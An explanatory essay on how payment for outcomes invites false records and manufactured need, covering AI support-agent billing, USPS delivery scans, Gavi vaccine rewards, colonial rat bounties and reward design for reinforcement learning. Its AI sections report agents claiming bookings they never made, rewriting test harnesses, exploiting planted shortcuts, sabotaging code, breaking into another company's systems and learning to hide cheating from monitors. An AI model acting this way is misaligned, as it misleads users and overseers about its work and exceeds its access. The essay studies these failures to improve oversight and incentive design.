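Let s be the share of customers whose problem the agent solves, and g the share of the others who give up without saying anything. If silence counts as success, then:

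resolution rate = s + (1 − s)g

In an invented example where the agent solves 50% of problems (s) and 50% of the unhelped customers give up (g), the rate is 75%. Raising s to 60% brings the rate to 80%. Keeping s at 50% but making the agent so tiresome that g rises to 70% brings it to 85%. In general, an extra percentage point of s adds (1 − g) points to the rate and an extra point of g adds (1 − s), so discouraging people raises the rate more than helping them whenever g is larger than s. Discouraging them may also be much easier, since an agent can wear people down without knowing anything about their problem.

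Each definition would encourage different habits in an agent trained on it. Intercom doesn't charge when the agent's last message is a clarifying question and the customer never replies. This sensibly protects buyers, but an agent would learn to guess a customer's printer model, for example, instead of asking. Salesforce's rule would reward an agent for keeping the customer talking for a second turn and for asking for feedback only when the customer seems pleased. HubSpot's rule requires only one reply with a source attached, so an agent would learn to send a help article early, whether or not it is relevant.

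If an agent tells customers to wait five working days for a refund, the 72-hour limits that HubSpot and Zendesk use will pass before anyone has a reason to complain. Customers would be silent for those three days whether the advice was true or the agent had reported a refund it never issued.

Zendesk's language model helps a good deal here. Suppose it approves every real success and wrongly approves a share f of the silent failures. Then:

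resolution rate = s + (1 − s)gf

If s and g are still 50% and f is 20%, the rate is 55%. An extra point of problems solved now adds 0.9 points to the rate, while an extra point of customers giving up adds only 0.1. Without the check, both added the same amount.

However, the agent can now raise its rate in a third way, by making failures look like successes. Each extra point of f adds 0.25 points to the rate. The model judges the text of the conversation, so a confident, polite and wrong answer is more likely to pass than an honest admission of doubt. The 20% would probably rise during training, because the agent would be rewarded for whichever phrases led the model to approve failures. Zendesk could limit this by keeping the billing check out of training and by having people regularly review a sample of approved conversations.

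### The vendors' answers

Vendors have a reasonable case for counting a customer's silence as a sign of help. Someone who asks for a shop's opening hours and gets them has no reason to write back, so a vendor that charged only when customers said thanks would go unpaid for much of its useful work. Their rules are also clearly better than charging for every conversation, as HubSpot did until April 2026 at $1.00 each.

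They also have specific replies to the problem of frustrated customers. Sher points out that Fin hands the conversation to a person when it detects frustration, which costs the buyer nothing, and advises buyers to set rules that make this happen sooner. Zendesk uses a separate AI model to confirm every resolution it charges for. Raje told Martin that Salesforce chose fixed rules to minimise disputes, and that it can give buyers full transcripts if one arises. The transcripts would let a buyer check that Salesforce applied its rules correctly, but they wouldn't usually show whether the customer's problem went away.

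Competition should also help, since a shop that loses customers to a bad bot can switch vendors. This protection is weaker if the shop mainly wants fewer calls to its staff, because the shop saves money when customers give up, at least until they shop elsewhere. It is weaker still for a public agency such as SSA, whose callers can't get their pensions from anyone else.

The published success rates don't show how many problems the agents solved. Salesforce reports that its technology resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. If it counted them by a rule like the one it now bills by, the 70% includes any customers who left in silence with their problems unsolved. The agent could have solved only 50% of the problems if 40% of the other customers left in silence (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). It would have solved the full 70% only if every customer it failed to help asked for a person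 or complained.

A buyer could survey customers who went silent to estimate how many had their problem solved. If 400 randomly chosen customers answered a one-question survey and 280 said their problem was solved, the buyer would know the share to within about 5 percentage points, and could agree to pay for 70% of silent conversations instead of all of them. The people who gave up might ignore the survey too, so the buyer should also check whether customers in the sample contacted the company again about the same problem by phone, email or bot.

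## Recording work that was not done, and how checks catch it

A vendor that counts a silent customer as helped is basing the count on something that happened, but other records report work that was never done. The risk of such false records is greatest when whoever gets credit for the work also records it, because typing "delivered" can be much faster than making the delivery.

### Parcels scanned before they leave the building

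The US Postal Service (USPS) times each package from acceptance to the first delivery attempt. The carrier ends the timing with a "stop-the-clock" scan, choosing an event such as "Delivered" or "No Access" on a handheld device. Carriers are supposed to make this scan at the address.

In the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Package Delivery Scanning* (2017), auditors searched 2 billion scans from the second half of 2016 for ones that staff had made away from the delivery address. They concentrated on 25.5 million scans made between 7 p.m. and the carriers' departure the next morning. Location data placed 15.3 million of these outside the local post office, which the auditors didn't question, and 1.9 million inside it. The other 8.3 million had no location, mostly because they came from older devices without GPS.

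Postal managers objected that staff have good reasons to scan some parcels indoors, such as those on hold for a customer on holiday, but the auditors had already excluded these. The 1.9 million improper scans, about one in every thousand, are a minimum because the search would have missed a false scan that a carrier made on the street at noon.

Many of these scans identified the right parcel but recorded the wrong time and place. When a device failed on the route, carriers photographed the barcodes with their own phones and scanned the photographs back at the office. They should have used a manual mode that lets staff enter the true delivery time. Some didn't know about it, and others avoided it because the performance report counted every manual entry as a failure.

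At seven of the 12 offices that the auditors visited, staff entered stop-the-clock scans for undelivered parcels to clear the end-of-day report, which listed every parcel without such a scan. Supervisors could have used a "Delivery Delay" scan, which notified the customer of the problem without stopping the clock. Supervisors at six offices didn't use it, in some cases because district officials thought it would encourage carriers to bring parcels back. Parcels with a delay scan also stayed on the report, so an office that recorded its failures honestly looked worse than one that hid them.

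The problem has continued. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Field Operations Service Review* (2025) counted about 1.1 million stop-the-clock scans inside delivery offices in February 2025. The earlier figure covered only part of each day, so the two figures don't show a trend. Of 72 offices that auditors had visited, 58 had fewer improper scans than before. The auditors had focused on struggling offices, some of which would probably have improved anyway, but the result is still encouraging.

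Underreporting of delayed mail was harder to fix, because managers have to report their own delays. The auditors returned to 21 offices and found 133,863 delayed pieces at 20 of them. Managers had reported 37,392, or 28%, and ten offices had reported none. Managers told the auditors that they lacked time or didn't know the rules, which is believable for a form that carriers fill in by hand. But an office gains nothing by reporting delays, because senior managers assume there are none when they see no report.

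### Checks that only look for a record

Many post offices check their scans every day. *Delivered, From the Wrong Place* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes a 2026 audit of five post offices around Boston. In Lawrence, staff had improperly scanned 505 packages inside the office in three months, marking 74% of them as delivered. The postmaster and an evening supervisor monitored scanning daily, but they only confirmed that each package had a stop-the-clock scan. A package with no scan fails this check but one with a false scan passes, so the check gives staff a reason to make false scans.

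In Medford, managers told carriers to scan packages for a university as delivered before leaving, because its mailroom wasn't following the pickup process. Staff scanned 270 packages early and marked 269 of them as delivered. In Brockton, managers wanted to end the measured delivery time for packages that customers had asked the office to hold. Nobody has alleged an intent to deceive, and carriers took the Medford packages to the university afterwards. But a customer who sees "Delivered" and has no package can't tell whether someone stole it or the office marked it delivered too early.

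Checking only "Delivered" scans would also miss many improper scans. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Mail Delivery, Customer Service, and Property Conditions Review* (2023) found 2,726 improper scans at one post office in Stockbridge, Georgia, over three months in 2022, and only about 28% of them were "Delivered" scans. The rest recorded other events that ended the measured delivery time, such as a failed delivery attempt.

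USPS has since added location-based alerts, live dashboards and a three-second camera timer after each scan. Newsroom America's *USPS Cuts Away-From-Doorstep Scans by 1.45 Million* (2026) reports that 12 million packages were still scanned away from the delivery location over four months. If the 1.45 million reduction covers a similar period, these scans fell by about 11%. Checking a scan's location is much better than checking only that the scan exists, but it only establishes where the device was, so a carrier at the right door can still mark a parcel as delivered and leave it in the van.

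### Twenty dollars for each extra vaccinated child

Governments can also be paid according to records they keep themselves. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, began a scheme in 2000 that paid governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Gavi took the number of children from the governments' own administrative records.

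*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. In the 51 countries that Gavi paid up to 2006, governments had reported 13.9 million additional children vaccinated, while the surveys implied 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, but at $20 per child the survey figure would have justified about $150 million. The newspaper Nation lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Guinea, Liberia, Mali, Niger and Pakistan among the countries with the widest gaps.

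Gavi replied that no measure is perfect and that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because they depend on mothers' memories. Lower survey figures would explain a gap in the level of coverage much better than a gap in its growth. Surveys that always missed one vaccinated child in ten would still record nine tenths of any increase, but these recorded only about half. Forgetting could account for the rest only if it had become much more common over the period.

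Gavi's other, stronger defence was that its board had deliberately chosen administrative data, because managers need timely figures and because the board wanted to build up governments' own record-keeping instead of creating a parallel system. Household surveys take place every few years, too rarely for annual payments.

A clinic can over-report without anyone lying, for example by counting the same child twice or including children from a neighbouring district. A government that receives $20 for each extra child counted has little reason to look for these errors. Christopher Murray, one of the researchers, told reporters that an incentive to over-report, "either intentionally or unintentionally", will always exist when payment depends on performance.

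Gavi had been auditing the data. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries that had two audits each between 2002 and 2005, covering 421 health units. Reporting quality improved, and so did vaccination coverage in eight of the nine, but without a comparison group the study can't separate the effect of the audits from other changes. The audits also only tested whether reports were consistent and matched the underlying records. This can catch a district that inflates its clinics' totals, but it is a poor way to catch a clinic that records vaccinations it never gave. Only someone who visits the family can catch that reliably, which is why the audits and the surveys could give such different impressions of the same scheme.

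Gavi froze its reward payments in December 2008, according to Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008). When it later designed a successor scheme, it checked governments' figures against estimates by the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which draw on surveys as well as official reports. This was a limited improvement, because Lim et al. had found that those estimates also showed more progress than surveys did.

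### AI agents that report success

An AI agent often writes the only account of its work that a user will read. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking system sometimes returned an error. Users were happier when told that the booking had gone through, and they gave their ratings before they could find out whether it had. The assistant learned to claim bookings it hadn't made.

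The models were small and are now old, but the fault came from when the rating was given, and a more capable model wouldn't change that. A developer could easily avoid this fault here by checking the booking database before giving any reward.

Checking the database isn't always enough, though. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited tests that researchers use to compare AI agents. One of them, τ-bench, includes an airline's customer service desk and checks whether the booking records end up in the right state. In some of its tasks, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, so the records should stay unchanged. An agent that did nothing got credit for 38% of the airline tasks. The agent made no false claim. The evaluators credited it with correct refusals because, like the postmaster in Lawrence, they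 were checking for a trace that could be there even if the work had not been done. They could fix this by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why it had refused.

Coding agents can tamper with the record more directly, since they may be able to edit the tests that score them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems worth 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Without being prompted to, the model learned to redefine the function that ran the tests and collect the points without solving the problem.

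### How often recent models take a shortcut

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily 12 models exploit shortcuts. The models played 21 text-based games with access to a set of files in which the researchers had planted the shortcuts. These included a hidden file containing the answer and a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, a model could also read its opponent's instructions or alter what the opponent saw. Because the researchers knew where every shortcut was, software could record each use without a person or another AI having to judge.

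On average, the models used a shortcut in 17.2% of trials, each made up of three consecutive games. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%. The rate varied as much by type of shortcut as by model. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answer file but exploited the bug in 28% of trials, so a developer who tested only the answer file would have seen no cheating.

In a separate experiment with five models, hacking became more common as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate for every model, but not to zero. Threatening to replace the models if they lost made little difference, though two hacked slightly less.

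These figures don't measure how often models make false claims to users. Opening the hidden file counted as a hack even if the model was only looking around, and the ordinary instructions gave the rules of the game without forbidding the model to look at the file. Each model had only five trials per game, and newer models have replaced several of the 12 since the spring. A model's behaviour with one kind of shortcut didn't predict its behaviour with another, which is more useful to know than the figures for anyone deploying an agent.

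### From faked tests to other misconduct

Learning to fake test results may also change a model's behavior more broadly. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with an exit code that the testing software counts as success. They then trained it on real coding tasks where these tricks worked.

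After the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other misconduct that nobody had trained it to commit. In one test, researchers asked it to help with code for a project on detecting reward hacking, and it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in conversations, but some misconduct remained when it worked as an agent.

The researchers also told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. This suggests that the other misconduct came from an association the model had learned from its training text, where people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and not from the cheating itself. The remedy is odd because the developer accepts the cheating in order to limit its effect on the model's other behavior.

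The team gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks that it knew were vulnerable, so the result doesn't establish how often ordinary training causes such a spread. But it does mean that a false record of one task can harm a developer beyond that task. Wong and colleagues mention a suggestion that reward hacking helps explain a 2026 incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

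### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a false record earns its writer 1, and auditors catch it with probability p. If they catch it, the writer loses the 1 and pays a penalty F. On average the false record is then worth:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × F

This is negative only if F is greater than (1 − p)/p. With a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed 0.95/0.05 = 19.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty must exceed |
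|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

Clawback only takes back the payment, so F is zero. At a 5% chance of being caught, a false record is still worth 0.95 of the payment on average. Medicare's recovery of its WISeR payments after a successful appeal therefore returns the money but does little to deter false records.

The chance of being caught, p, depends on what the auditors look at as well as how often they look. If they inspect 10% of records and recognise half of the false ones among them, p is 5%. In Lawrence, supervisors looked at every scan but would have recognised none of the false ones, so p was zero and no penalty, however large, could have deterred false scans.

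Few employers could fine a carrier the value of 19 deliveries, but a payer can impose a similar penalty on an organisation by checking a random sample of its records and extrapolating to the rest. If auditors check 5% of a clinic's records, each false one they find represents about 20, so the payer withholds payment for 20. The clinic loses the payment for the false record and for 19 others, which is the break-even penalty. This works best for organisations with thousands of records, because the result for an individual with three false entries a year would depend mostly on luck.

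Large penalties also punish honest workers for auditors' mistakes. If auditors wrongly reject 1% of true records and the penalty is 19, an honest record is worth 0.99 − 0.19 = 0.80 on average. If they wrongly reject 5%, it is worth nothing on average, and honest workers do no better than dishonest ones. A payer who relies on rare audits and severe penalties therefore needs auditors who almost never reject true records.

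It may be cheaper to change what an honest admission earns. If recording a failure truthfully has payoff h, and a false record has probability p of being caught, lying is unattractive when the penalty F exceeds (1 − p − h)/p. With p at 5%, a worker who loses 0.5 by admitting a failure needs a penalty above 29 to stay honest, while one who gains 0.5 needs a penalty above only 9. Postal staff who avoided the manual mode stood to lose by admitting a failure. But a carrier who earns half the pay for a delivery by reporting a locked gate has less reason to ring the bell, so the payer can't set h too high. The same calculation applies to the booking assistant, which would have had less to gain from a lie if reporting "the system returned an error" had also earned some reward.

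### Penalties during AI training

For an AI agent, F is a number in the reward function, so a developer can set it as high as the calculation requires. The developer also needs a monitor that runs during training and catches enough of the false records. Wong and colleagues tested this on their programming tasks by simulating monitors from the true answers and flipping some of the labels at random. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming that the model solved around 35% of the problems. The model's behaviour after training was broadly in line with such calculations.

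The expected reward for honest work depends on how often the model can solve the problem. Adding easier problems to the training reduced cheating, which fits Roth and colleagues' finding that models hack more in harder games. Postal managers can similarly give carriers manageable routes, so that they have fewer undelivered parcels to explain.

Wong and colleagues also tried two monitors that a developer could build: a second language model that judged the answers, and a probe that read the first model's internal activity. When they simply penalised whatever these monitors flagged, most training runs still ended in cheating. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, even where the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training. A realistic monitor tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer, and training can exploit that pattern, while the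 simulated monitors made random errors. Penalising only the cheating that a monitor catches can also teach an agent to conceal it.

These experiments used one small model, and the simulated monitors needed true labels that developers rarely have. But a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how it will do once a model has trained against it. Human inspectors face a similar problem. The English hospitals that brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits knew the dates in advance. An inspector who visits on 5% of days, always in the same week, cannot catch anything in the other weeks, so the days also need to be random.

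### Measures the provider can't reach

The intended recipient of a service is often the best witness to whether it was delivered. *Package Delivery Scanning*, a USPS Office of Inspector General audit of the Chicago district, followed up a warning about falsified scans by analysing scan data and reading customers' social media posts, both of which supported the warning.

Payers can systematically ask recipients what service they received, as household surveys do, but the answers are reliable only if the provider can't influence them. Federal News Network's *Postal Service employee manipulation schemes impacted customer service scores, report finds* (September 2026) reported that widespread manipulation of USPS customer surveys by employees had contributed to a jump in satisfaction scores. A survey is independent only when someone other than the provider chooses the sample, contacts the respondents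 and keeps the forms.

A payer can then use the survey to scale down the claims, as with silent support customers. By Lim et al.'s figures, Gavi could have paid for 53% of the additional children that governments claimed (7.4/13.9). A single correction for all 51 countries would have underpaid those that reported accurately because of the others' errors, so each country would have needed its own correction and a survey large enough to calculate it.

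The equivalent for an AI agent is a held-out measure, a check that developers never use as a reward. For the booking assistant, they could check every booking claimed in a random sample of conversations against the database, and use the result only to decide whether to release the model. Training would then put no direct pressure on the assistant to pass this check.

Developers can still make a held-out measure unreliable by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the assistant, all of which make false claims in 10% of conversations. It checks 100 conversations from each and keeps the version with the lowest rate. Chance alone would make that version's rate look like 4% or 5%, though it is no more honest than the rest. The team can get an unbiased estimate by checking the chosen version again on conversations it did not use to make the choice.

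## Creating the need for the service, and the case for rewarding states

Even a true record can hide a wasted payment, if whoever earns money for a repair also caused the damage. Suppose each repair pays b and costs c to carry out, and causing the damage costs d. If nobody charges for the damage, one round of breaking and mending earns:

profit = b − c − d

Each round of creating a problem and fixing it leaves things as they were, so a payee who profits from one round can repeat it for as long as the payments last. A coding agent that earned a point for every bug it fixed could insert bugs and then fix them. This would take almost no effort, so even a tiny reward would make it worthwhile. Extra work can also arise without anyone planning it, as when taxpayers with unresolved cases call the IRS again.

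### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French rulers of Hanoi paid residents to kill rats, and some residents began breeding them. The American historian Michael Vann told Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that he found the first trace of this in a French colonial archive. Bored with tax documents, he ordered a file on the "destruction of animals in the city" and found more than 100 sheets recording daily rat kills. On the radio programme Freakonomics in 2012, he read out totals including 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June.

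The French had recently built sewers under their part of the city. Rats could breed in the sewers without predators and climb into houses through the toilets. Plague was spreading from southern China, and researchers had just linked it to rat fleas. In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, another interview with Vann, Franceschini says the city's sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt the rats.

The bounty was roughly a penny per rat. Officials didn't want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for only the tails. About three months later, they discovered live rats without tails just outside the city. Some people had been cutting off the tails and letting the rats go so they could breed. Others ran rat farms in the suburbs, and smugglers brought rats in from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Asking for whole rats would have stopped people releasing tailless ones, but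 the farmers and smugglers could still have delivered whole rats.

The daily totals don't show how many rats came from farms. They may not even include rats killed for the bounty. On Freakonomics, Vann said the totals came from hired exterminators who worked before the bounty began, but Franceschini dates the bounty to April, when the totals start. Nobody counted the rats still alive. The episode is therefore good evidence that people bred rats for the money, but not that Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

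### Cobras and pigs

In a more famous version of the story, British officials in Delhi supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, residents bred them, and the breeders released the snakes when the officials cancelled the bounty. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. Bibek Debroy calls it apocryphal in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), and Vann would like economists to say "rat effect" instead.

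The bounties themselves were real. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the breeding claim through newspapers and official papers, where it first appears in connection with Madras, not Delhi:

| Year | Source | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | A London newspaper, on Madras | "It was alleged" that people bred cobras, though wild snakes seemed almost unlimited |
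| 1877 | Government of Bombay | A refusal to raise rewards because this would encourage breeding, with no actual case cited |
| 1887 | Bombay Natural History Society | An opinion that breeding was "highly improbable" |
| 1891 | Joseph Fayrer, medical adviser to the India Office | An argument that breeding would never pay, because snakes grow so slowly |

The naturalists thought the rumour came from people who found wild eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the snakes were venomous and earned a reward. Fayrer in effect argued that d was too high for the loop to be profitable. He supported bounties, so he had a motive to dismiss the objection, and the naturalists' opinion is better evidence. The Society, a conservation group, isn't neutral either, but it found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The lack of records makes the popular version very doubtful, though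 it doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra.

In 2007 Fort Benning, an American army base in Georgia, offered a bounty of $40 a tail for wild pigs. Local meat processors told Freakonomics that people had tried to buy tails from them. A piglet cost $5 or $10, so anyone who bought one and turned in its tail would have made at least $30. Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher at Auburn University, had estimated that the base had around 1,000 pigs at the start. A year and a half later hunters had reported more than 1,000 kills, but his tracking and trapping data showed the population was growing.

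Nobody knows how many of the tails came from elsewhere, but cheating wouldn't explain the growth in the pig population, because buying a tail from a farm adds no pigs to the woods. More likely causes were the end of a drought and the food scraps that the base gave hunters as bait, which fed many more pigs than the hunters shot. The army spent about $125,000 in three years. It couldn't tell from the number of tails that the bounty was failing, but it could from Holtfreter's estimate of the pigs still alive.

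### A vacuum cleaner, a bicycle and a boat

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe the same loop in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects can do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again. They suggest rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead, for example with a point for each clean square at each time step.

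Their vacuum cleaner is hypothetical, but Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the start, earning reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

Brad Knox, a reinforcement learning researcher, gives a simpler version in a talk, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A robot on a grid earns 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. If it starts five steps away and goes straight there, it earns 5. If it steps back and forth for 100 steps, it earns 50 and never arrives. Subtracting 1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal avoids this, because the total is then minus the number of steps taken.

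In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that their agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

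The game replaces the targets, so the boat, unlike the vacuum cleaner, doesn't create the need for its own service. A penalty for damage that the agent causes therefore wouldn't have stopped it. Greater skill wouldn't have prevented the bicycle agent's failure or the boat's, though both agents are primitive by current standards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

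### Potential-based shaping

Engineers give rewards for progress because an agent that never succeeds by chance can't learn from a reward for success alone. Extra reward given to help learning is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out how to add it without letting an agent gain reward by repeating a loop of actions.

The designer first gives every state of the world a number, Φ, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus:

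F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. If γ = 1, delay makes no difference, and the bonus is simply the change in potential. Suppose the agent goes from state A to B to C and back to A. Its bonuses add up to:

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any loop adds up to zero.

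For the vacuum cleaner, let Φ be minus the number of dirty squares. With five dirty squares, cleaning one changes the potential from −5 to −4, for a bonus of +1. Dumping dirt on a clean square changes it from −5 to −6, for a bonus of −1, so the robot earns no net bonus by making a mess and then cleaning it up.

The same cancellation explains why the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. Over a task of T steps, starting in state s₀ and ending in state s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to:

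γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the task. It also goes to zero if the task continues forever, γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gets the same total bonus and their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus without this form will change the best policy in at least one environment.

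With γ below 1, a loop can earn a positive bonus, but no more than standing still. If γ = 0.9 and ten squares are dirty, dumping dirt on another square earns 0.9 × (−11) + 10 = 0.1. Cleaning it up earns 0.9 × (−10) + 11 = 2, which counts as 1.8 because it comes one step later, for a total of 1.9. A robot that does nothing for both steps earns 1 and then a discounted 0.9, which also totals 1.9.

### Why the state of the floor is a better reward

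A designer might be tempted to use the +1 and −1 as the robot's whole reward. Suppose a room has two dirty squares, the robot has eight steps, and it can clean or dirty one square per step. With γ = 1 and no reset of the potential at the end, four plans would score:

| Plan | +1 per cleaning | +1 per cleaning, −1 per dumping | −1 per dirty square after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean both squares, then stop | 2 | 2 | −1 |
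| Clean both, then dump and clean three times | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Wait six steps, then clean both | 2 | 2 | −13 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | −16 |

A penalty for dumping stops the robot from gaining reward through the loop, but gives it no reason to avoid the loop or to clean promptly. The last column distinguishes all four plans because it scores the floor at every step. It also counts dirt that somebody else brings in. Similarly, a reward for finishing the race would ignore targets that the game replaces.

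A designer can add potential-based shaping to this state reward to speed up learning. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, all four plans, including the one that does nothing, receive the same total bonus of 2, so their ranking depends only on the state reward.

But the bonus can't fix a bad underlying reward. If the robot earns 1 per cleaning and loses nothing for dumping, each loop of dumping and cleaning still earns 1 after shaping. The guarantee also applies to the best possible policy, but real training may stop at a worse one. Knox warns that designers often overlook the guarantee's assumptions, including that the learner keeps a separate value for each state, which a neural network doesn't do.

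Many designers don't use a safe method. Knox and his colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found reward shaping in 13. Of the eight they examined closely, none used a recognised safe method, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward.

### How experts write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning design a reward, to see how such mistakes arise. The agent spent 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its goal was to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible.

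Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have rewarded the goal directly, with 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and any of the available algorithms could have learned from those rewards. But 97% of participants added rewards for something else.

Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and chose numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards over time. Just over half (53%) submitted a misspecified reward function, one whose best policy failed at the real task in at least some layouts of the grid.

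One participant's reward function gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking is reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever. An agent that stays at the water is usually hungry but not thirsty, so it keeps collecting 0.3. If it walks to the food, it may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 at every step until it gets back to the water. Another participant recognised that a positive reward for being only hungry would keep the agent at the water, yet gave that condition 0.5.

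The case for rewarding states still holds, even though the participants were scoring states. A clean floor is what the vacuum cleaner's owner wants, while being free of thirst only helps the agent to eat. Rewarding every step in a merely useful state gives the agent a reason to stay there. Potential-based shaping avoids this. If the designer sets the potential Φ at 0.5 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is, then with γ = 1 the agent gets 0.5 for quenching its thirst, loses 0.5 when it becomes thirsty again and gets nothing for waiting at the water.

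The participants were mostly students working on one artificial task, so the 53% isn't an error rate for professional engineers. Still, a real task rarely has a correct answer that fits into four numbers. Testing in easy conditions could also have hidden many of the errors, because 83% of the reward functions were sound when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were sound when they were in opposite corners.

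Trial and error can also make a reward function look good because it suits the algorithm used to test it. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected a version that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and another that helps the agent learn it, so that the first can still measure success if the second changes.

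### Ranking whole histories

Knox's main test for a reward function requires no training. The designer takes two complete histories that everyone concerned would rank the same way, adds up the rewards in each, and checks that the better history has the higher total.

For a self-driving car, one history could be a drive that ends halfway in a crash, and the other could be staying parked. Everyone would prefer that the car stay parked. But if the reward is 1 for each stretch of road covered and −1 for a crash, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0. Knox and his colleagues were able to apply this test to nine published reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher than staying parked.

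A reward function can pass this comparison and still reward too much risk. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50, which is the right order. A car with a 10% chance of crashing then has an average score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so driving scores higher than staying parked, although few passengers would accept that risk.

To make the car stay parked whenever its chance of crashing exceeds q, the designer needs a crash penalty of:

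10 × (1 − q)/q

The crash penalty has the same form as the penalty for false records. For a limit of one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty is 99,990. Knox converts each published reward's break-even risk into kilometres per collision and compares it with the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers. He also warns about software that clips rewards. If a successful trip scores 1 and a crash −1,000,000, clipping scores to between −1 and 1 changes the crash penalty to −1, and the car would drive even with an almost even chance of crashing.

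The ranking test also applies to a bounty, such as one Hanoi might pay for rat tails. In one scenario, hunters clear the sewers and the supply of tails runs out. In another, rat farms deliver 10,000 tails a day and the sewers stay full of rats. The city would prefer the first scenario but would pay far more in the second.

The difficulty is that designers have to anticipate cases like the rat farms. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy will misrank some pair of policies, so a reward can pass a few comparisons and still be unsafe. Designers can find histories they didn't anticipate by recording agents during training and asking people to rank the recordings without seeing the scores. One recording of the boat in the lagoon and one of a finished race would have been enough to reveal the problem with its reward.

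## What goes wrong when outcomes are paid for

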